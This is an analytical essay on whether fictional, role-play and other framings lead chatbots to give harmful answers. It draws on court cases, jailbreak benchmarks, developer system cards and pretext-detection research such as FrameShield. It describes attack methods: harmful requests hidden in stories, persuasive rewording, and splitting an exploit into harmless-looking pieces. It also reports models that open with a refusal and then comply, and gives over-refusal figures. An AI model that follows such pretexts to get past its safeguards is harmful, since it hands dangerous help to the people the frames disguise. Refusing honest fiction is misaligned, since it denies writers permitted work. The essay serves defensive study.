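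A team of about ten agents and prosecutors had already tried to sort Valle's chats with 24 people. They decided that his chats with 21 of them were fantasy and those with the other three were real. The lead agent testified that the fantasy chats "used the word 'fantasy'", while in the real ones people shared names and photographs and said they were serious. So the sorting relied partly on what the participants said they were doing.

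The judges found no material difference between the chats that the prosecution called real and those it called fantasy. Both groups contained photographs, prices, dates and claims of surveillance, and many of the "fantasy" chats did not contain the word "fantasy". One evening, Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" chat, and an hour later he discussed kidnapping the same woman with someone else in a "fantasy" chat.

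The evidence in Valle's favor was mostly his conduct. He never learned his contacts' real names, tried to phone them, or acquired the equipment he described. The planned dates passed without comment, and three of the kidnappings were planned for the same day in places thousands of miles apart. But he had also searched online for kidnapping methods, and he had lunch with one of the women during the period when he was discussing her, though his wife and baby came too. The court decided that this evidence against him wasn't enough to exclude reasonable doubt.

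A chatbot would have seen little besides the words. The prosecution's team read thousands of messages, and its distinction between real plans and fantasies still didn't survive an appeal, which supports the view that a written frame shows little about intent. But the court saw no evidence that anyone on the team had special training in making that distinction. The jury and the appeals judges also disagreed about the evidence as a whole, with the jury convicting and the judges splitting 2–1, as the ABA Journal reported. The majority found only that the government hadn't proved the chats were more than fantasy, not that they were harmless.

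One detail of the Valle case does support reading the signals. Valle told a contact that he wasn't sure of the address of the woman he had lunch with. He shared her photograph and real age, but gave a false last name, date of birth and birthplace. The court counted this in his favor because he was hiding details that could have helped someone kidnap her. Withholding them resembles the weakened act in animal play. It was more convincing than the word "fantasy" because a real conspirator would have had to withhold information useful to the plot to imitate it.

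The other case was about a manual for contract killers that Paladin Press published in 1983. Ten years later, a man who had bought a copy followed its instructions and murdered three people. The victims' families sued the publisher. Advertisements for the book had described it as "for academic study only!"

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial court took this disclaimer as an attempt to dissuade readers from doing what the book described, and dismissed the case. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), holding that a jury could find the disclaimer to be "transparent sarcasm" meant to entice buyers, and that a few such phrases couldn't change how anyone would understand the detailed instructions that followed.

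The ruling decided only that the constitutional protection of free speech didn't block the lawsuit, and left open whether Paladin was liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's appeal, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the case then ended in a settlement under which Paladin stopped selling the book.

Paladin had also made the unusual concession, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended criminals to use the manual. That makes the case a weak guide to publishers who admit nothing. But the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* describes a later lawsuit in Oregon in which Paladin made no such concession. The court let the claims go forward anyway, because the book's content and marketing made the intention clear.

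The same article reports that the author, who used a pseudonym, is believed to have first written the book as a crime novel. If so, the instructions still worked after someone removed the story. A person who asks for the burglar's lesson under a pretext hopes to do the same thing, discarding the story and using the instructions.

Valle's words described terrible acts but gave nobody the means to commit them, so the court looked to his conduct to determine what he intended. Paladin published working instructions, and the court could infer the publisher's purpose largely from the text and the way it was sold. A chatbot that writes a burglar's lesson is more like the publisher, since the danger is that a reader will follow the text. This is only an analogy, and neither court decided what a developer would be liable for.

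The Fourth Circuit still gave frames some weight. It expected that almost any film, song, news report or novel depicting a crime would be safe, because the context would show a legitimate purpose. But the court was judging finished works, whereas a model has to decide whether to help before the novel exists, and may never see more than one scene of it.

The courts also had a different standard of proof. A criminal court acquits when the evidence is ambiguous, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. A developer deciding whether to release dangerous instructions may reasonably refuse on the basis of the same ambiguous chat, because a mistaken refusal is less serious than a wrongful conviction.

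### Making the signal cost something

People who want models to recognize play and pretense can reply that developers chose to make chat anonymous and could restore some of the restraints that discourage coyotes from faking play signals.

Accounts with a history would restore repeated interaction. Someone who has spent a year drafting a crime novel with a chatbot has given more evidence of good faith than someone who opened an account this morning, and has more to lose. Suppose that a user would gain G from a pretext, that the developer catches misuse with probability q, and that a user who is caught loses an account worth L to them. The user can expect to gain from cheating only if G is greater than q · L. If a thief would gain $50 from the pretext and the chance of being caught is 5%, the account would have to be worth at least $1,000 to the thief to deter them.

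The weak point is q, because a coyote knows at once when a playful bite turns into a real one, but a developer rarely finds out that somebody has used a lockpicking lesson from a story to open a padlock. Relying on account histories also puts new users at a disadvantage, and criminals can buy or steal old accounts.

Verified access comes closer to a costly signal in the corrected sense. A company that tests other firms' security can easily prove that it exists and has permission, while a criminal would have to forge a business or steal an identity, and might leave a trail that investigators could follow. Economists would say that verification replaces cheap talk with a claim the receiver can check. Anthropic is waiting for this kind of check before it unblocks high-risk cybersecurity work.

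Verification suits professions with employers and licenses much better than it suits fiction. Anyone can write a novel, and requiring a publishing contract would exclude most of the people who do. Verification also establishes who someone is, but not what they intend today. Valle, for example, had legitimate access to restricted databases as a police officer, and he used it to look up a woman he had discussed kidnapping. The appeals court threw out his computer-crime conviction for the search, but nobody disputed that he had broken his department's rules.

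The model could also ask follow-up questions about the scene. If three answers were independent and each twice as common among honest writers as among dishonest ones, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that the writer is honest by eight. But someone who has prepared a cover story will probably pass all three questions, so the answers are not independent, and they would not help the model distinguish that person from an honest writer.

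Keeping a story coherent over many messages used to take effort that would have deterred some people. It takes much less now that another chatbot can invent the plot and characters and answer any questions about them. The remaining effort may still put off casual users, and most people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were amateurs.

Being content with a scene that omits the method is one sign of play that is still hard to fake. But the model can see this sign only after it has left the method out, which is too late to help it decide whether to include the method in that scene. The sign could still affect how much the model trusts the user later in the conversation, although a patient attacker might accept one vague scene and then ask for an accurate one.

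How much this matters depends on how valuable the answer is to an attacker. Few people will build up an account or invent a novel to learn how to open a common padlock, so even an easily faked cue may stay fairly informative on subjects like that. The more dangerous the information, the more effort an attacker will put into looking like a writer, so the cues are least reliable on the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.

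## Whether fictional frames still get harmful answers from current models

All four defenses rest on the assumption that a fictional frame can still get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. That was true in 2023, but developers have since patched against those jailbreaks, so the frame may matter less now. To check this, researchers need to give a model the same request with and without the frame, then judge whether the framed answer would really help someone do harm. Recent studies tend to do either the comparison or the judgment of harm well and leave out the other.

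### Stories and poems

The highest recent figures come from Icaro Lab, a group with ties to Sapienza University in Rome. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models from nine companies with 40 short cyberpunk stories that the lab wrote by hand. Each story contained a harmful request, and the prompt asked for a literary analysis. The researchers sent each prompt as a single message and left the companies' default safety settings on. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a 5% sample.

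On average, 71.3% of the answers were harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 33%, and Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout had the highest, at 94%. Twenty of the 26 models gave harmful answers more than half the time. The tales' success rate also varied by subject, from 95% on manipulation and 89.7% on cyberattacks to 51.5% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 46.2% on loss of human control over AI. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers train models hardest to refuse requests about weapons, and that manipulation blends into a story more easily than a technical procedure does.

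In an earlier study, the same group put harmful requests into verse, and 62% of the answers from 25 models were harmful. The later study also included all 25 models. On average, Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to fewer than 35% of the poems and to 47.5% of the tales. Some of OpenAI's smaller models had answered no more than a tenth of the poems, but all of its models answered at least 35% of the tales.

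A poem changes the style of a request without pretending that another activity is going on, so it isn't really a frame in Goffman's sense. Bisconti and colleagues attribute its success mainly to mismatched generalization, since safety training contains little verse. They think the tales add competing objectives, because analyzing a story is a legitimate task that a helpful model should do.

It is harder to say how much of the 71.3% is due to the frame, because the study reports no results for direct requests or for ordinary fictional prose with the same meaning. Its first hypothesis was that the tales would work better than either. Some of the 95% for manipulation could therefore come from requests that the models would have answered anyway, as many models did with the forbidden questions of 2023. That is a less likely explanation for the weapons figure, if developers really do train hardest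 on that subject.

Some of the reported figures also seem inconsistent. The breakdowns by subject and company cover only the ten best-performing prompts, which should have a higher overall rate than the full set of 40, but both rates are 71.3%. Haiku 4.5's rate is 35% in the introduction and 33% in the results.

The judges counted an answer as harmful if it contained instructions or technical details, even if the tale had already supplied them. Some of these answers may therefore have only summarized the user's own text, which OpenAI's rules allow. But according to the paper, models reconstructed and elaborated on procedures, which would go well beyond a summary.

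When models refused, they usually turned down the analysis in general terms or gave a very short answer. Even the resistant models rarely pointed out the harmful request inside the tale. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that these refusals came from general caution rather than from recognizing the attack. If so, the same models would probably also refuse some legitimate requests from literature students. The study can't measure how many, because all 40 of its tales were harmful.

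All the models in the study now have successors. Icaro Lab has kept the prompts private but offers researchers controlled access. Testing late-2026 models on the same tales, and on the same requests without the fiction, would largely settle whether the fictional frame still gets harmful answers.

### One request in seven framings

Kanke (2026) did include the bare request in *DeflectBench*. Kanke asked four models to answer a claim with a bad argument, such as attacking the person who made it or changing the subject. The test used 80 claims, ranging from the result of the 2022 World Cup to the Earth being flat, and seven ways of framing the request. Two other models judged the 23,990 answers without being given the prompt or the name of the model that wrote each one. The table shows how often each model refused under five of the framings.

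| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Debate coaching | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Free choice among three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek and Grok hardly ever refused under any frame, but the frame largely determined whether Claude and GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request in which the user admitted to manipulation and none framed as coming from a debate coach. The claim itself mattered much less, as average refusal rates for the 80 claims spanned only 11 percentage points.

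This is close to what the goal-and-framing account predicts, since the goal stays much the same while the framing moves the model from refusing to answering, or the reverse. But Kanke points out that the framings changed several things at once, including the role, the format of the answer and the stated purpose. In the last row of the table, letting the model pick a fallacy reduced refusals about as much as the coaching frame did, even though it involves no character, story or classroom. The role may therefore explain little of the coaching frame's effect.

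The coaching frame also changed what the models wrote. Between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers named the fallacy next to the example, as a real coach would. In Goffman's terms, the models treated the task as a demonstration and added the brackets that mark it as one. Kanke leaves open whether labeled examples do less harm. A reader who sees the label is presumably harder to mislead, but the user can delete it. A label wouldn't help in the padlock case, because the method opens the lock with or without one.

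The results also show that taking users' word about the frame rewards them for lying. GPT-5.5 refuses a campaigner who admits to being one, but writes the argument if the campaigner claims to coach a debating team.

Bad arguments do little harm and are already common, so a model that supplies them at a coach's request might still refuse to help with explosives. The test also used only English and one message per conversation, and no person checked the judges' labels.

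### Old templates and new persuasion

By 2025, the best-known role-play prompts had largely stopped working on some leading models. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, relaxing some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 variations of each. DAN-style prompts had very little effect, and the two models were most vulnerable to a historical framing, which presents a harmful request as a question about the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted that framing better than the Claude models did, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more susceptible.

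Both Claude models also failed on a few questions asked without a jailbreak, so jailbreaks didn't cause every failure. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The grader tended to mark a model down for declining tactfully or steering the user elsewhere, when a blunt refusal would have passed.

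Claude Opus 4.1, a close successor to Opus 4, gave harmful answers to 47% of Icaro Lab's tales. The requests and the judges were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, this model family resists DAN but answered nearly half of a new set of stories, so it has probably learned to resist particular prompts rather than fictional framing in general.

A much larger outside test somewhat supports this. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

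| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including DAN-style role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, including role play and hypotheticals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording in response to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row pools six kinds of template, most of which are unrelated to role play. Franco applied each kind to every request, so even if every success in that row had come from the role-play template, it would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5.

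Persuasion worked more often because another model wrote a new justification for each request. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, a single rewording with no feedback worked on about one request in thirteen, almost as often as the much more laborious search in the last row. Newer releases evidently don't automatically resist framing better than older ones.

Some of the difference between the models comes from empty replies. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the prompts in the second and third rows. An empty reply can't be harmful, but it also doesn't show whether the model or a filter around it refused. The gap remained among the persuasive prompts that got a reply, with success rates of 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and is more confident in the direction of the difference than in its size.

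These figures still don't give a success rate for fiction, because the persuasion attacks mix role play and hypotheticals with appeals to authority. None of the four kinds of attack in the study was a bare request. Violence or gore was one of Fable 5.1's weakest subjects, where the second and third kinds of attack together succeeded 27.6% of the time. Franco gives a novelist writing a violent scene as an example of a framing that works there. An honest novelist may want that scene, and OpenAI's rules allow gore in fiction, so for this subject it's hard to tell whether the frame disguised a harmful request or made the request legitimate.

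In a sample of successful persuasion attempts against Fable 5.1, roughly a fifth of the answers opened like a refusal or a lesson in self-defense, then supplied what the request had asked for. A keyword judge would have marked many of these answers as safe, the opposite of its mistake with the honest heist scene.

### Jokes

Jokes are the least well measured of these frames. None of Kanke's seven framings was a joke, and Franco's persuasion attacks don't isolate the effect of humor. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, one attack that got a harmful answer from o3 had a jokey tone, but it also used several technical tricks, any of which could have been why it succeeded.

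A controlled comparison would give a model the same request plainly, as a joke, and as a story. It would also have to check whether each answer contained harmful information, because a model can play along without providing any. For example, it might respond to a joking request for help opening a padlock by suggesting a serenade.

### What the developers report

Developers can test their models on far more requests than outsiders can. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, staff who read the test transcripts found that failures in several subject areas were concentrated in requests framed as mockups, fiction or role-play. The model was more willing to produce material under these framings than when the user's harmful intent was clearer.

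Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for them (September 2026) reports that reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when a user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic adds that such patterns were not pervasive.

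Mythos 5 is the less restricted version of Fable 5, so Anthropic's reviewers and Franco compared the same two underlying models, and both found a change in the same direction. This makes it less likely that Franco's switch to a newer attacking model explains the whole difference. Anthropic's finding is also similar to the historical framing that worked best on Claude in 2025. Several of the frames that still succeed present the request as serious work, such as teaching or research, so a defense that looked only for make-believe would miss them.

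The overall failure rates in these tests are low. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer and the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused. Both cover 16 subject areas and seven languages. The first figure in each cell is for the model with no system prompt, and the second is for the model with the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

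| | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 3.66%, then 1.46% | 5.33%, then 0.47% |
| Over-refusal | 0.09%, then 0.47% | 0%, then 0.34% |

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system prompt removed about nine in ten of the harmful answers and added very few refusals. Businesses that build on the bare model have no such instructions unless they write their own.

None of these percentages measures how often fictional frames get harmful answers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the test requests used one, so the word "concentrated" doesn't give us a probability. A test set with many fictional requests would produce many fictional failures even if the frame made no difference. The staff's impression that the model would have declined some of these requests without the fictional frame is better evidence, though subjective. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions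 about illegal drugs, where the model refused the explicit request but then gave practical detail in the name of reducing harm.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, from September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges, but gives no success rates and no breakdown by frame. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This bears on the dispute over signals that are easy to fake, because it lets the system use evidence from outside the prompt, which a user can't change by writing a better story.

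### The model and the product around it

All of Anthropic's percentages above are for the model without the classifiers and monitoring that surround it in normal use. A frame that gets past the model's training may still fail against the full product. In June 2026 people argued over whether a jailbreak has to defeat the model's training or the full product.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic said the method had got the model to continue after refusing, which it called a familiar limitation of nearly all language models, and that the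 separate classifiers guarding against the worst misuse were still working. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

The answers Fable 5 did give would seem to result from a jailbreak in the usual sense of the word. Anthropic was using a narrower definition, under which the attack must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about the word. Anthropic's definition is better for judging whether the public is in danger, while the broader one is more useful for testing whether a frame changes what a model does.

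A second dispute had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon reported that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

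Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

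Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only material that is probably harmless but falls within the classifiers' safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

Neither dispute provides much evidence about fiction in particular, since Pliny described using several AI agents and the published accounts of Amazon's method don't mention a story or a role. They do show that the same model can score very differently depending on what surrounds it. When outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on, the results were much better than Franco's. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Another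 firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that each looked harmless and then using a weaker model to help. Requests that stated the real objective were blocked.

According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest model, the system automatically passes many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. For Fable 5, the substitute was Opus 4.8. In Franco's tests, which left out the production safeguards, persuasion and repeated rewording together worked on 9.24% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% with Fable 5. The substitute is therefore more vulnerable to these attacks on a subject that triggers the switch. The switch protects the public mainly through the substitute's lower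 capability and any safeguards it has of its own.

The strongest classifiers also cover only a few subjects. Icaro Lab's tales worked best on manipulation. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where the same two kinds of attack succeeded 45.6% of the time. A classifier for exploits or pathogens isn't designed to stop a story about controlling a frightened partner. For such requests, the outcome depends much more on the model's own training and the system prompt, which are the defenses a new frame is most likely to get past.

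## Whether a detector can tell a pretext from honest fiction

Since new frames can get past a model's training, a developer might add a separate detector for pretexts. Recognizing a request for fiction is easier than telling whether it is a pretext. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, had OpenAI's o4-mini sort real ChatGPT conversations and checked 300 of its labels by hand. When the model labeled a conversation as a request for fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of such requests.

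Pretexts and honest requests both ask for fiction, so a detector needs some other difference to tell them apart. The role alone doesn't seem to provide one. Johnson (2024), in *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks*, tried to predict from a role-play prompt, with no harmful request added yet, whether it would jailbreak a model, but most kinds of classifier couldn't.

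### Changing one thing at a time

*Hiding in Plain Text*, the 2026 paper that describes a prompt as a goal G and a framing F, also proposes a detector. Farzam and colleagues wanted it to identify the framing separately from the goal. Because the same words express both, they needed prompts in which one changed while the other stayed the same.

They called the collection GoalFrameBench. The harmful starting prompts came from PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request, and the harmless ones came from publicly available safety tests. For each starting prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten versions with the same framing and a new goal, and up to ten with the same goal and a new framing. In the padlock story, a new goal might have the burglar teach his apprentice to bake bread, while a new framing might replace the burglar's lesson with a locksmiths' training day.

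This produced 5,286 prompts, including the originals. The researchers then added the goals as plain requests with no framing, which brought the total to 6,269 prompts. They formed 86,824 pairs that shared a goal and 89,419 pairs that shared a framing from these prompts.

### Separating goal from framing

A small neural network called ReDAct learns from these pairs. It reads the activations of a language model whose own weights stay frozen, and turns them into two lists of numbers, a goal vector and a framing vector. During training, two prompts with the same goal should get similar goal vectors, and two with different goals should get dissimilar ones. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

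loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two prompts that share a goal, each s⁻ is the similarity to a prompt with a different goal, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose s⁺ is 0.9 and there is only one prompt with a different goal. If s⁻ is also 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers s⁻ to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.13. The framing vectors have a matching loss of their own.

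Two more terms keep the vectors useful. One penalizes overlap between the goal vector and the framing vector. The other requires a decoder to rebuild the original activations from the two vectors, so that ReDAct can't discard information.

Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap because not every goal fits every framing. A tale about a medieval locksmith could hide a question about padlocks, but it could hardly hide one about cheating in an online exam. They also expect that removing all of the overlap would destroy signals a detector might need.

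The separation is only partial, as measured by η², the share of the variation in a vector that a label explains. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector, and the framing explained 18%. The framing vector was much more mixed, with 22% explained by the framing and 18% by the goal. For Mistral 7B, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. In one set, the goal explained slightly more of the variation in the framing vector (26%) than the framing did (25%).

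A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Farzam and colleagues trained a separate copy of ReDAct on each one. The goal signal and the framing signal peaked at different layers, which suggests that models handle the two at least partly separately. The researchers leave the explanation to later work.

### FrameShield

The detector itself, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It needs a reference set of about 1,200 harmless prompts and works in four steps:

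1. Measure the average framing vector in the reference set and how the vectors vary around it.
2. Center and rescale the framing vector of a new prompt, so that a typical amount of variation counts the same in every direction. Call the result z.
3. Set aside the directions that account for 80% of the variation among the harmless prompts, and take the squared length of what remains: s(x) = ‖z − PPᵀz‖², where PPᵀz is the part set aside.
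4. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for harmless framings.

Suppose there were only three directions and harmless prompts varied mostly along the first two. A new prompt with z = (1, −2, 3) would score 3² = 9, because only the third number counts. FrameShield's score therefore leaves out the ways harmless framings commonly differ and rises with differences that are rare among them.

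One version of FrameShield uses activations from the model's last layer. Another uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. The last column shows accuracy on test prompts with kinds of goals that were missing from the reference set.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, new kinds of goal |
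|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The selected-layer version beat JBShield on all eight models, with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.94 against JBShield's 0.59 to 0.75. On the original PAIR prompts, the last-layer version reached 0.81 to 0.97 and beat JBShield on six of the eight. The models are small and open, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and several are old. The method requires access to a model's activations, so a developer could use it on a larger model, but an outsider couldn't use it on Claude or GPT.

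The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its accuracy and F1 scores imply one if half of the test prompts were harmful, which the paper doesn't state. F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On Vicuna 13B, the selected-layer version would have caught about 87% of the jailbreaks while flagging roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts. On Llama 3, it would have flagged almost no harmless prompts but caught only a little over half of the jailbreaks. So the threshold, which should flag about 5% of harmless framings, may flag a quite different share in practice.

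### Whether it detects framing

FrameShield is based on the assumption that harmless prompts present their goals differently from jailbreaks, but many of the harmless prompts in GoalFrameBench don't. They include fiction, such as chapters of novels and scenes from films, but GPT-4.1 wrote it, often by putting a harmless goal into a framing taken from a jailbreak. If a burglar explains how to pick padlocks in one prompt and how to bake bread in the other, a detector that used only the framing could not tell the prompts apart. To the extent that FrameShield did tell such prompts apart, it must have used something other than the framing.

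If the detector uses something besides framing, it is most likely the goal, since the framing vector still contains a good deal of information about it. Tests with new kinds of goal offer some support. A detector that depended only on framing should work equally well whether the goal is fraud or malware, yet accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5 and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna 13B. But it rose on three other models, so the evidence is mixed. Farzam and colleagues read the same table as a sign that the method generalizes well.

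Information about the goal may make FrameShield a better detector, because it matters a great deal whether the lesson is about padlocks or bread. But if FrameShield uses this information, it is partly checking content, and its results are weaker evidence that a detector can tell when a framing is dishonest.

Even if FrameShield read every framing perfectly, it could still confuse honest fiction with a pretext, because it looks for unusual framings, and an unusual framing need not be dishonest. It might give a high score to a novelist who wants a heist narrated by the padlock and a low score to a thief who asks for a conventional crime story.

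The decisive test would fix the detector's threshold first and then count how many honest requests for fiction from real people, including requests for dark scenes, it flagged. Farzam and colleagues didn't do this, and DoubtProbe's tests don't include it either. The test could now be run on the fiction-related conversations that Gupta and colleagues identified and released, although someone would have to remove any pretexts first.

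### Giving the detector a list of tricks

A simpler approach is to tell a capable model what kinds of pretext exist and ask it to look for them. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this with their seven families of jailbreak. They had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, and collected 1,364 conversations. About half of these used role play, fiction or a supposedly harmless context such as research. These attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for conversations that used no special technique.

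The detection test used 91 successful jailbreaks. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It recognized 65.9% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts without the list and 78.0% with it. Adding the list corrected 13 misses and introduced 2 new ones, a split that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 missed 18 attempts both with and without the list.

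The list therefore made GPT-5 more likely to flag jailbreaks. It may also have made GPT-5 more likely to flag harmless conversations, but the test included none, so a detector that flagged every request would have scored 100%. The results also aren't broken down by technique, so the improvement on fictional pretexts could be larger or smaller than the average.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. In a separate test where it also saw the model's replies, it identified 22% of the technique families the researchers had labeled, or 26% with the list. These misses are a problem if a developer wants to treat a fictional pretext differently from, say, a coded message. They also make it harder for a human reviewer to see what prompted a flag.

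Judging intent directly isn't obviously easier. In one example from *Friend or Foe* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both misclassified a harmful request as general curiosity when choosing among three possible intentions.

### What honest requests look like

A detector that learned what honest fiction looks like from polite, tidy examples would encounter very different fiction in real use. Gupta and colleagues studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users of a free chatbot had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. About 34% involved fiction, which here includes role play, fan fiction and erotica. But 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

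Automatic filters had marked 35% of the fiction conversations as toxic, compared with only about 7% of the rest, going by the paper's totals. About 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit, which explains some of the difference. The filters also react to violent subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), violence accounted for 81.5% of what one of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged in the study's sample. Much of the flagged text was educational, historical or news material that merely mentioned violence, so a murder mystery could easily set off the same filter.

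Some of the WildChat fiction may have been a pretext. The chatbot needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits, and nobody knows what users did with the answers. But most of those 67,744 toxic conversations were probably not attempts to extract dangerous instructions.

Persistence is also a poor sign of bad intent, because revising a story produces a similar series of prompts to rewording a jailbreak until it works. Users in WildChat often wrote long, very specific prompts and sent them again with small changes. One user revised the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. Gupta and colleagues call people who do this for long periods "infinite story demanders" and think many of them enjoy the variations.

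Role play can be just as dark. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them. They collected about 5.76 million character descriptions and analyzed 1,468 of the most popular and a random 1,000.

| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
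| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

About 8% of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang. This figure comes from character descriptions, which show what the creators wanted and not what happened in the chats. Still, a detector that treated threatening characters as suspicious would flag some of the site's most popular fiction.

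The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts about the site. One user described practicing better ways of coping by role-playing situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes. This user had a real-world purpose for the fiction and was still being honest. Goffman would have called it a rehearsal, which is a key. A detector therefore can't treat every real-world purpose behind a story as a sign of deception.

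### Harmless stories that models refuse

Even without a detector, models refuse some honest requests for fiction. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Thirty-five of them are requests to play a role, such as a mage who kills with dream magic. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted full refusals separately from partial ones.

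| Full refusals | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless role play | 0% | 8.6% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
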